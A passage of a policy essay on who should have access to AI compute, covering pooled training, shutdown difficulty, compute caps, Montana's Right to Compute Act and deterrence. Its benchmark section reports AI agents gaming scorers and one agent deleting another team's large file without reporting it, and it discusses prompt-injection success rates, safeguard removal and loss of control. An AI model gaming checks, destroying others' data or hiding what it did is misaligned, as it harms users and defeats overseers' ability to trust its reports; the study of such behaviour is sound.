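Nobody knows what e or μ would be for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single race with one winner and no government that punishes carelessness. If the lead changed hands every few months, as it often has, a developer would have less reason to risk everything to be first.

### How much safety varies already

In the simplest version of the model, every team chooses the same level of safety, but real developers differ widely on at least one measure. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published a tracker that includes a test of how often AI agents cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 per cent. The highest rates were 50.9 per cent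 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which Gray Swan ran each variant five times. An agent cheats if it fools the scoring system, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or does something it should not. In one case, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

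Nobody lost control of an AI in these tests. Gray Swan is concerned that, because developers reward models in training for passing checks, a model can learn to pass them without doing the task, and may then do the same when more is at stake. That is plausible, but cheating on small tasks is only indirect evidence of how a model would behave in a crisis.

Another test produced similar results for the worst performers but different results for the best. On CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, Grok had a 78 per cent chance of cheating, Gemini and DeepSeek 75 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 11 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Muse Spark 1.3 came second with 39 per cent, so any OpenAI model in that ranking must have scored at least that high. The two tests use different tasks, and CheatBench probably used older OpenAI models, but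 the exact order of the leaders still shouldn't be taken too seriously. Cheating is also difficult to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for it, but the monitor can miss cases, so AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

No single score can measure a model's safety, also. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best in Gray Swan's test of hidden malicious instructions, where up to 15 attacks compromised it 2.3 per cent of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, failed 94.3 per cent of the time. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself, though it develops other tests with Nvidia.

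These results support both sides. Grok and Gemini come from companies with some of the world's largest clusters, so allowing only rich, established developers to train models would not guarantee that developers are careful. But open-weight models from Nvidia, Moonshot and the Chinese company Z.ai were also among those that cheated most. If new developers' models behave similarly, more developers would mean more unsafe models. Regulators would probably learn more from testing each developer's models than from counting developers.

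### The no-off problem

Testing is of little use if nobody can act on a bad result. In June 2026 a single US government order took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline everywhere. Nobody could shut down a model on a decentralised network this way. Long calls this the "no-off problem" and considers it the main risk that paid pooled training would introduce. The model keeps running as long as enough machines to hold it stay connected. If it were good enough at influencing people, it might also persuade more machine owners to join.

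Giving contributors shares in a model makes its growth harder to control. A more capable model earns them more, so they have the most to lose by leaving when the model has become powerful enough to worry about. Even if they all left, outsiders might replace them to collect the income. Shareholders in an ordinary AI company have a similar interest in continuing, but a government knows which executives to contact and which buildings to cut off.

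A simple calculation illustrates the difficulty. Suppose 20 participants each hold a complete copy of a model, and each has a 95 per cent chance of obeying an order to switch it off. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

0.95^20 ≈ 36 per cent.

With 70 participants, the chance of success is about 3 per cent. Police could return to the ones who refused, so the real chance would be higher, but the model might do a lot of damage in the meantime.

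Stopping a training run should be easier than stopping the use of a finished model. If 19 of 20 equal participants left a run planned for ten weeks, the last one would need almost four years to complete it alone. A finished model of 70 billion parameters runs on two H100s, so a single holdout could keep using it. Anyone could do the same with a downloaded model from an ordinary company, so part of the problem comes from open weights rather than from how the developer trained the model. Kryś and colleagues add that running an open model for huge numbers of users still takes a large cluster, which a government can find. A network without central control could remove that last chance to intervene if it also ran models at scale.

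Today's networks are far from that. Covenant-72B depended on a central validator and rented storage, and had few enough participants that someone could contact them all. Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant AI changed the training schedule partway through because fewer participants had joined than planned, and later reduced the size of the updates when progress slowed. A company that can change a run in these ways can presumably end it. Pluralis had even more control over Pluralis-8B, which could not run without the company's own machines.

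Covenant AI could therefore have stopped the training, but it cannot recall the finished weights, because it published them, along with copies from earlier in the run, under a licence that lets anyone use them.

### Would pooled training still lower the total risk?

Long argues that training a model jointly on many contributors' hardware would make AI safer, despite the no-off problem, because it could reduce several other dangers. Contributors would share ownership and decisions, so no single company would control the model. Countries too small to train a frontier model could contribute hardware and gain a say in the shared model's design. Developers would also have less reason to race if they could build a better model together than alone.

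That last benefit depends on the network becoming larger than every company's cluster. Until then, it is another competitor, or several, because Covenant AI, Pluralis, Prime Intellect and Nous Research run separate projects. Shared decisions also depend on how voting works. Long accepts that people who contribute more compute will have more influence, and the people voting on whether to shut down a profitable model would be the ones earning money from it.

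He also claims that openness would entirely remove the danger of hidden harmful behaviour in a pooled run, because everyone would know the training data, the methods and any later changes. That is too strong. Knowing these details would help investigators, but, as Hooker emphasises, developers still find it hard to predict what a model will be able to do from its size and data. Nobody can read a trillion tokens to look for the few that might create a hidden behaviour, and in an open run a malicious participant could introduce one through the updates. Openness may even intensify competition. In the racing model, teams that know each other's capabilities usually take more risks than teams that know nothing, although the model doesn't cover openness about safety.

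To counter misuse, Long proposes a model that nobody can extract from the network. The network would spread the model's weights over so many machines that reassembling them would take more computing than training a new model. People could then use the model but could not copy it and strip out its safeguards, and any change would need the network members' approval. This would address a real weakness of open weights, but it would also make it harder for outside auditors to examine the model's internal workings, which conflicts somewhat with the openness Long wants.

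Distributing a model across a network of clusters could make it easier or harder to shut down. If no copies existed elsewhere, shutting down the network would end the model. But if the network's members refused to shut it down, the authorities could not stop the model by seizing one cluster.

Much of this technology was missing when Long wrote in 2024. He listed five properties that a network would need at once, including tolerance of malicious members and the ability to train models too large for any one machine, and no system had them all. Contributors' work was hard to check partly because chips round numbers differently, which slightly changes the results. Covenant-72B also lacked unextractable weights, since each participant worked with a complete copy.

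Better checking would also have a drawback. Long suggests that while checks are imperfect, outsiders could in an emergency spend heavily to spoil a dangerous run with bad contributions. Perfect checks would protect legitimate runs from sabotage but remove that option. The only one left might be to physically disrupt communications.

Long does not estimate how large any of these risks are, so his conclusion about the total is a judgement. Current networks have only some of the benefits he describes. They are more open than most companies and a little less concentrated, but they have not slowed the race or kept weights from being copied. Their central parts also make them easier to stop than the system he has in mind. The no-off problem would become serious if developers removed those parts before members had a reliable way to agree on a shutdown.

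### What a global limit would ask of hardware owners

Some campaigners and researchers want governments to agree to cap the compute used in any training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for how such a "Compute Pause Button" could work, without claiming that governments are ready to adopt one. Two of the team belong to groups that campaign on AI risk, PauseAI and Think Safe AI.

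Hardware owners would have duties from the moment they bought their chips:

- They would enter the chips in a global register and document every change of ownership, and inspectors could check where the chips were after the sale.
- Sellers and cloud companies would verify who their customers were.
- Owners of large clusters would need a licence to run them, and might have to use chips that stop at a set amount of computing.
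- Auditors would examine records of how owners had used their compute, and authorities could fine violators or seize unregistered chips.

Governments could also restrict exports and cap the number of chips manufacturers produce. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the arrangement to income tax, in which employers withhold most of the tax in advance and auditors look for evasion afterwards. A panel of experts would regularly revise the limit and could lower it if a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed.

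Other proposals borrow from nuclear treaties. One that Ansari describes combines national rules based on compute with an international AI agency and an agreement on chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All of them need ways for states to check on each other, which are the least developed part. Cloud providers' billing records are available now, and power use can already reveal a large data centre, though not whether it is training AI or forecasting the weather. Reliable meters inside the chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become common. If work began in the spring of 2026, they would be common between late 2031 and 2034. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that leading developers could reach dangerous capabilities as early as 2027 or 2028, so an agreement in time for that would have to rely mostly on records, inspections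 and export controls.

Wide access would make such an agreement harder to run, because inspectors would have more sites to visit and more owners to license. National clusters add another difficulty, because the government enforcing the limit would also own the hardware. Many governments buy their own compute so that no foreign authority can interrupt its use, and a global limit would require them to give up some of that independence. Ansari suggests that the chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard, but they can do so only in states that let them in.

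## Who is owed access, and who may impose risk on others

A global limit on training would restrict access to compute for governments and companies that may have a right to it. Whether they have that right is a moral question that a risk forecast alone cannot settle. A defendant is entitled to a lawyer even though lawyers sometimes get guilty people acquitted. A doctor may not test a drug on an unwilling patient, even if the drug is very probably harmless. Similarly, people might be owed access to compute even if their access adds some danger, or have no claim to it even if the added danger is very small.

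### Living at someone else's mercy

Many people think of freedom as the absence of interference, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty. On that view, a hospital that rents its AI from a foreign company loses no freedom as long as the company doesn't interfere. Republican philosophers, who take their name from an old tradition of thought and not the American party, disagree. McBride's *Freedom as non-domination* recounts how their ideas have gained ground since Philip Pettit published *Republicanism* in 1997. They understand liberty as non-domination, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as independence from arbitrary power. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the slave's good treatment depends on the master staying kind.

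Either interference or domination can therefore occur without the other, which *Digital Domination* (2025) treats as the main advantage of applying this idea to AI. For example, a supplier can dominate a customer without ever interfering, while a tax inspector who follows a law that citizens can change interferes with them without dominating them.

Applied to compute, the principle implies that a person or country is wronged when someone else has unchecked power over compute they vitally need, even if the power is never used. Much depends on how vital the need is and how unchecked the power is. Losing the system that schedules a hospital's operations could kill patients, whereas three weeks without a chatbot is a nuisance. Customers whose supplier must give reasons and answer to a court are also much safer than foreign users of Fable 5 were in June 2026, when they lost access because a government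 they could not vote out ordered it without explanation.

One objection to freedom as non-domination is that it is impossible, because some group could always gang up on you if it chose to. Republican theorists can reply that people need protection in any situation likely to arise, and that nobody can be protected in every conceivable one. But this makes non-domination a matter of degree, so a government cannot use it to determine exactly how much independence to seek.

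Contracts with several suppliers and stored open-weight models would remove much of any one supplier's power without everyone having to own a training cluster. Owning hardware matters more when no court or contract can restrain the supplier, such as when the supplier's own government orders it to cut off access.

Pettit extended the idea to relations between countries in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), but he is mainly concerned there with states that properly represent their people. An autocrat who wants a cluster to escape foreign pressure has a weak claim on this ground, since he already has unchecked power over his own citizens. The principle can also count against access, because a developer who can publish a dangerous model at will has unchecked power over everyone else's safety.

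### A share for those who pay or contribute

People may also claim access because they bear the burdens of AI or supply what goes into it. Ellie Boldman, a Montana state senator, argues in an opinion piece that her state would provide land, water and electricity for data centres and get few permanent jobs, while "out-of-state millionaires" took most of the value (Boldman, in *Montana should be first to ban data centers*). She has requested a bill for the 2027 session that would ban large data centres throughout the state, rather than seeking a bigger share for Montana.

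A community that wanted a share could take it as tax revenue, cheaper electricity or reserved computing time, but only the last is access to compute. People who bear a burden are usually owed fair compensation, but that doesn't settle what form it should take.

The claim to compute based on supplying training data has a similar weakness. If a model learns from 10 trillion tokens and one author wrote a million of them, roughly the length of eight novels, that author supplied one ten-millionth of the text, which is a weak basis for claiming access to a cluster. A small language community has a better case, because its texts are scarce and no other group can replace them. Yew and colleagues add that companies selling "sovereign" AI present themselves as providing a resource, which can hide what they take from the buyer, including data.

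Need could be a stronger ground for access than contribution. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and many are in the "Compute Desert", where the big cloud providers offered no AI chips. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that downloadable models are one of the few ways for poorer countries to build up their own AI capacity, so restricting them would deepen an existing inequality. But the gap may partly close by itself, since the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes replies that training has not become similarly cheap, and that a country that buys cheap AI from foreign companies depends on their platforms instead of their hardware.

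That reply works better as a point about domination than about fairness. A clinic in Malawi that can use an excellent model for a few dollars a month receives much of the benefit, but a foreign company could still take the model away.

### Rules that users had no part in making

The developer of a model that millions of people consult also chooses what it should refuse and how it should describe disputed facts. OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets, as disputed between South Korea and Japan. South Korea's government does not accept that there is a dispute, and Yew and colleagues report that the answer prompted Korean efforts to develop national models. Another motive for developing such models is to serve local languages better. SEA-LION, a model developed by Singapore's government, has outperformed leading companies' models on Indonesian languages.

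The argument from self-government is that people should have a say in the rules they live under. A cheaper service from a foreign company doesn't give them that say, and owning hardware doesn't fully give it either. *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides AI sovereignty into data, compute, models and norms, and a country could own plenty of compute while using a model whose norms came from California. The country could also change many of those norms with little compute, since fine-tuning an open-weight model is enough to alter what it says about a few islets. The argument therefore supports access to weights and a modest cluster more clearly than access to frontier training.

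A government's preferences can also differ from its people's. The Korean models might reflect what most Koreans believe about Dokdo, but a ruler could use the same argument to justify a model that praises him. Yew and colleagues quote other researchers' warning that projects presented as digital sovereignty may often hide an ambition to tighten control. A national model gives people more self-government only if they can influence the rules their government writes into it.

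### When people may expose others to risk

The people whom a catastrophe would harm have not agreed to the risk, and their interests weigh against all these claims to access. But a right not to be exposed to risk, taken literally, would forbid far too much, including driving, since every driver slightly endangers strangers who never consented. The opposite approach permits anything whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms, but that could allow one group to benefit from endangering another.

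The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson takes a middle position in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override it. In his view, exposing someone to risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic roughly qualifies, because drivers endanger one another but all benefit from roads and deliveries.

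A calculation shows why small risks can still need justifying. Suppose 1,000 developers each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster that kills one billion of the world's eight billion people. The yearly risk that one developer imposes on each person is

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 8) = 1 in 8 million,

which most people would ignore. All 1,000 together impose a risk of about 1 in 8,000, or a million expected deaths a year. That is close to the toll of road traffic, which the World Health Organization puts at about 1.2 million deaths a year. (The figures for developers are invented, and the size of the real risk is very uncertain.) Each developer could truthfully say that its own contribution was negligible, so Hansson's test makes more sense for the whole system than for a single cluster.

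AI does worse than traffic on that test. Courts can usually make a careless driver pay, but no developer could compensate the victims of a disaster on this scale, and perhaps nobody would be left to sue. Hansson and Hélène Hermansson suggest, in *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (2007), that analysts examine who decides on a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. For AI the answers come apart:

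| Decision | Who decides | Who benefits | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a frontier model | The company, within its government's rules | Shareholders and paying customers | Nearly everyone, if the model causes a catastrophe |
| A state trains a model on its own cluster | The government | Its citizens, or only its rulers | Nearly everyone, including people abroad |
| A developer publishes a model's weights | The developer | Anyone with the hardware to run them | Nearly everyone, with no way to recall the model |
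| A state stops others from training | That state | People protected from misuse, and existing developers | Those left dependent on the existing developers |

The lack of consent is therefore an objection to today's developers as well as to newcomers. A farmer in Peru has not agreed to OpenAI's training runs or to those of a future Indonesian laboratory. Anyone who would allow OpenAI's runs but forbid the laboratory's needs a reason other than that OpenAI came first. One such reason, which may hold in some cases, is that the established company is more careful or better supervised.

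Restricting access also imposes risks, as the last row shows. If only a few actors controlled frontier AI and someone used it to seize power, the victims would not have consented to the restriction. No policy has everyone's consent, so a government cannot use universal consent to choose between them.

Supporters of wide access could go further and argue that spreading compute would make the exchange more like traffic, because more countries would both create risk and benefit from it. This would be fairer in one respect, but Hansson also requires the system to work to each person's advantage, and sharing a danger equally doesn't meet that requirement if everyone ends up worse off. People in countries that still had no cluster would face more sources of risk and have no more say than before.

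The objection is strongest against irreversible steps near the frontier, such as publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. It is weak against a university that trains small models, because a would-be attacker can already download a more useful one. Between these extremes, Hansson's test supports access when the people exposed to the risk receive some of the benefit and have some influence over the precautions.

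### The nuclear bargain

Some proposals for limiting training runs borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, which divides its members into two classes. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to sharing it.

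Advocates of wide access to compute can cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence that states expect something in return for restraint, since most would probably not have given up nuclear weapons for nothing. The treaty also supports advocates of restriction, because it is evidence that nearly every country will accept unequal rules if the danger is great enough. Few states have nuclear weapons today, although historians disagree about how much of that is due to the treaty.

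The treaty also relies more on consent than most AI policy does. States chose to join, though some were under pressure, and they can leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. India never signed, and has long objected that the treaty discriminates against states that didn't already have nuclear weapons. More than half a century later, the five states the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons still have them, so a country offered a similar bargain on compute would have good reason to ask what the leading AI powers would give up, and by when.

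The comparison with nuclear material does not hold for telling peaceful use from dangerous use. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons typically need about 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference. But the same H100 chip can train a medical model or a hacking model. Turning a medical model into a hacking model may also be quick. Gomes cites an experiment that undid a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20. A thief can also copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium.

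A state that gives up nuclear weapons can still have all the electricity it wants, but a state that agrees not to train large models gives up some of AI's peaceful benefits. A fair agreement would therefore have to offer it more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did, such as dependable use of other countries' best models. That treaty could also divide states into two classes by whether they had tested a bomb by a certain date. AI has no similar test, because a leading model can look ordinary within two years and most training is done by companies, which cannot sign treaties.

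Gomes proposes an international body somewhat like the IAEA, and warns that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative would push people who want the technology toward unmonitored channels. One smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. This case supports the argument only modestly, because smugglers want profit and might have continued even under a fairer arrangement.

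### A legal right to compute

Some American lawmakers want to make access to compute a legal right. Montana was the first state to do so. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, and the senator behind it had got a law protecting Bitcoin miners passed two years earlier.

The central provision of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on people's ability to privately own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is close to strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to a law. Computational resources include almost anything that handles information, from chips and networks to algorithms and sensors. The legislature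 based the right on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression.

A compelling interest must be "of the highest order", and there must be no less restrictive way to achieve it. The Act gives four examples:

- ensuring that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content;
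- preventing or ending nuisances caused by data centres.

The list does not include catastrophic misuse, but it is open-ended, and a court would surely accept preventing mass deaths as a compelling interest. Proving that a particular limit was "demonstrably necessary" would be harder, because there is no earlier AI catastrophe to cite as evidence, whereas a city can measure the noise from a data centre. Hansson's principle requires those who create a risk to justify it to the people exposed, while Montana's law requires the government to justify the limit, which its supporters see as the law's main purpose. They note that fraud and harassment remain illegal, so the state can still punish people who do harm (Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*). But punishing people afterwards is little use if the harm is irreversible.

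Lawmakers also weakened one precaution before passing the bill. Its title once required "shutdown capabilities" for infrastructure controlled by AI, but the final version requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator writes after deploying the system. The Mackinac Center, a think tank that wants Michigan to copy the law, nevertheless describes a shutdown mechanism as one of the law's requirements.

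The Act protects people who already own hardware or can afford to rent it, and only against Montana's state and local governments. Amazon could still cut off a customer in Montana, and federal export controls still apply. The Act therefore reduces domination by state and local governments but not by private suppliers. It also doesn't provide anyone with compute or spread the benefits of AI more fairly.

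Montana's Right to Compute Act has been most controversial for its effect on self-government. After a company proposed a data centre on 5,000 acres near Broadview, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require approval from two-thirds of the county's voters for any such project. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) quotes the chair of the county commission as saying, "We don't know what we have the power to do". *Montana counties take different approaches to data center regulation* (Drew) reports that the county's lawyers thought a state supreme court ruling on wind farms would probably block the vote requirement even without the Act. Missoula County nevertheless imposed a one-year halt on building or expanding data centres in July 2026.

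CubCloud AI, a Missoula company with 18 employees and a data centre of 850 square feet (about 80 square metres), wants to expand, but a new city zoning ordinance prevents it. The company sued the city on 4 November 2026, arguing that a blanket ban is not narrowly tailored (Fairbanks (2026), in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The city replies that the Act does not let data centre companies "locate wherever they please". CubCloud's chief executive, Joshua Rhines, agrees that large data centres need strict regulation but wants the rules to treat small firms differently, according to MTPR's *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (2026).

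That distinction is sensible and resembles the moral one between a university's small models and a frontier release, but the Act's text does not distinguish by size. A broad ruling for CubCloud could help the developers of a 5,000-acre campus just as much, and the company's lawyers hope to set a precedent for other states (Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026)).

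Other states have moved slowly. By late April 2026, New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia had five similar bills between them, according to LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*. Most follow a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts laws for state legislators. New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment in January but passed an ordinary bill in March. The Senate sent that bill for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's record of *relative to the right to compute* (2026). A committee approved Ohio's bill on 10 June, but the full House had not passed it by August.

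The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* differs from Montana's law in two ways. It explicitly protects developing and deploying AI as well as owning and using hardware. It also binds state agencies and local governments but not the legislature, which could still pass a law against dangerous training runs.

Elsewhere, legislators have become less welcoming to data centres. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that only 11 per cent of the data-centre bills in the 2026 sessions dealt with new or larger incentives for building them, down from 32 per cent in his earlier survey. In Montana, Boldman's proposed ban would test how firmly the Act binds the state. Legislatures can normally override their earlier statutes, so the ban's opponents would probably have to persuade a court that the right to compute is part of the constitution.

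## One holder, a few or many: how the risks trade off

Even where people have a legal right to own chips, governments influence how many organisations can train a model near the frontier. They can merge developers, subsidise new ones or restrict sales of hardware. The main danger would be that an organisation used such models to seize power if it alone could train them, but that one organisation caused a catastrophe if a thousand could. Whether wider access makes the world safer or more dangerous therefore depends partly on how many organisations already have it.

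### An illustrative model

The model below is a deliberately crude way to show the tradeoff, and its numbers are invented. A holder is an organisation that can train near-frontier models and decide for itself how to use them. With n independent holders,

total risk = s/n + n × p.

Here s is the chance that a sole holder would use its position to take power over everyone else. Dividing it by n assumes that each additional holder makes this harder. The second term is the risk of catastrophic misuse, where p is the chance that any one holder causes it over the same period. (Multiplying p by n gives nearly the same result as the earlier formula for many actors, as long as the total is small.)

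If s is 10 per cent and p is 0.1 per cent, the risks are:

| Holders | Concentration | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 3% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |

One holder and 100 holders are equally dangerous here, for opposite reasons. To find the safest number, compare what one more holder changes. It lowers the first term by about s/n² and raises the second by p. The two effects cancel out when

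n = √(s/p),

which is √(0.1 ÷ 0.001) = 10. With s still at 10 per cent, other values of p move the minimum a long way:

| p | Safest number of holders | Total risk at that number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2% |
| 1% | 3 | 6.3% |
| 10% | 1 | 20% |

Near the minimum, the exact number of holders hardly matters. With the original figures, five holders and twenty holders both give a total risk of 2.5 per cent. But people's estimates of p can easily differ by a factor of a thousand. Going from ten holders to 100 would cut the total risk from about 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent if p is 0.001 per cent, but would raise it from about 11 per cent to more than 60 per cent if p is 1 per cent.

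### What the model leaves out

The model is not evidence that a few holders are best. One of its terms always falls as the number of holders grows and the other always rises, so some number will come out safest whatever the facts are.

It also assumes that holders act independently. Ten companies could back the same coup, or one government could take control of all ten. If half of s comes from cases like these, 5 percentage points of risk remain however many holders there are, and the total for ten holders is 6.5 per cent instead of 2.

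In reality p depends on how capable a holder's models are and how good everyone's defences are. Suppose ten holders near the frontier each have a p of 0.1 per cent, and ninety other developers, several years behind, each have a p of 0.001 per cent. The ninety add only 0.09 percentage points of misuse risk and do little to restrain the ten, so their arrival barely changes either term. Better defences lower p for everyone, which raises the safest number of holders. That number doubles if p falls to a quarter of its original value.

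Holders are also very unequal. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. Economists often convert unequal shares into an equivalent number of equal ones by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares:

1 ÷ (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.05²) ≈ 1.7.

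By this measure, the three blocs count as fewer than two holders. If the holders are companies instead, Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading developers give a count of about 4.5. Which figure is more useful depends on how much power a government has to direct its companies, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that the US government has considerable power to do so.

Finally, the model leaves out racing, which begins as soon as there is a second serious competitor. With the original figures, one holder would be safer than ten only if racing added more than 8.1 percentage points of risk. The racing model discussed earlier gives much larger increases under some assumptions.

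### One Western project

Some people want Western countries to merge their leading developers into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, outlines a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would start with a pilot and could later absorb the remaining frontier projects. Davidson and Hadshar examined the general idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note.

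They expect a merger to reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Regulation could restrain separate companies too, and teams inside a single project might still compete. Competition can also make AI safer, because rivals have a reason to look for each other's faults and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining American compute could lengthen the US lead, and a developer with a long lead has time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. And if the US government had justified the merger as necessary to beat China, it might find a pause politically impossible.

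A single project could also be more or less secure than several. It would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but it would attract more serious attacks, and probably earlier ones. Some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a large enough project could be harder to protect than several small ones.

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Fewer outside experts would be able to detect a secret loyalty, and the merged project would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also work more closely with the government, under one president. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but it could later reverse that policy, whereas competing companies have to sell their models to survive.

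Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they stress how uncertain this is. They think how well either arrangement is run matters more than whether there is one project or several. They also doubt that rising costs make a merger inevitable. If AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue equally and both cover their costs.

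One objection to having several projects is that each is another chance to build an AI that escapes control, although projects that used similar methods might all succeed or fail together. Merging them might also slow progress, which would leave more time for safety research.

A global project would also remove the race with China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that it could give safety research a larger share of resources and make the development process more democratic. But the project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation between states, and it could become powerful relative to any single member. In the model's terms, it would reduce n to one and rely on good governance to keep s small.

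### Deterrence between states, denial for everyone else

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also reject a single project, but because rivals would attack it. They expect superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to threaten other states whether or not its developer kept control. They therefore argue that China would not wait quietly while the United States built it in a desert compound easily visible to satellites.

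They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance could start with espionage and then secretly corrupt the training run. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the site. Putting the data centre underground would offer limited protection, because insiders and hackers could still get in. Construction could also take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

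Hendrycks and colleagues want in particular to deter states from letting AI carry out AI research without people. In their example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think anyone who does this at full speed would probably lose control of the AI. They warn that racing governments might accept risks of 10% or more, whereas the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

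*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that deterrence is unlikely to work on terrorists, so advanced chips and dangerous models should be kept away from them, much as governments control enriched uranium. It recommends spreading a technology widely if it favours defence, and restricting it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. In its view, AI meets both conditions for restriction in biology and critical infrastructure. Power and water systems often run software that is hard to repair, because the system cannot stop or the company that wrote the software has closed. The paper accepts that frequently updated programs, such as the Chrome browser, are more resilient.

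The plan therefore leaves dangerous AI in the hands of a few powerful states and as few others as possible. Deterrence could fail even among those few states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which could lead to nuclear war.

More states would also mean more chances of a mistaken attack. If each rival has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging a harmless project and attacking it, the chance that at least one of ten independent rivals does so is about 40 per cent. Inspections could reduce such mistakes, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend them. Pooled training could weaken deterrence too, because an attacker would have no single building to hit, though this is a distant problem while pooled runs remain so small.

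### A frontier project for the middle powers

China and the United States would be the main holders in both of those plans. Many other governments want a third holder. Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers and policy specialists that includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, propose that these governments build it together. The group rejects separate national champions because they would duplicate costs and stay behind the frontier. The partnership would run many small experiments and a few large training projects that differ from one another. These would add technical variety, but they would probably count as a single holder because one body would govern them all.

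Abecassis and colleagues think the members' combined hardware could produce frontier models within a few years, though the members would need far more money to keep up. They count on five planned European sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each. If each chip is a little over twice as fast as an H100, 500,000 of them equal about 1.1 million H100s, less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who have moved to American companies, so the partnership would have to persuade many of them to leave.

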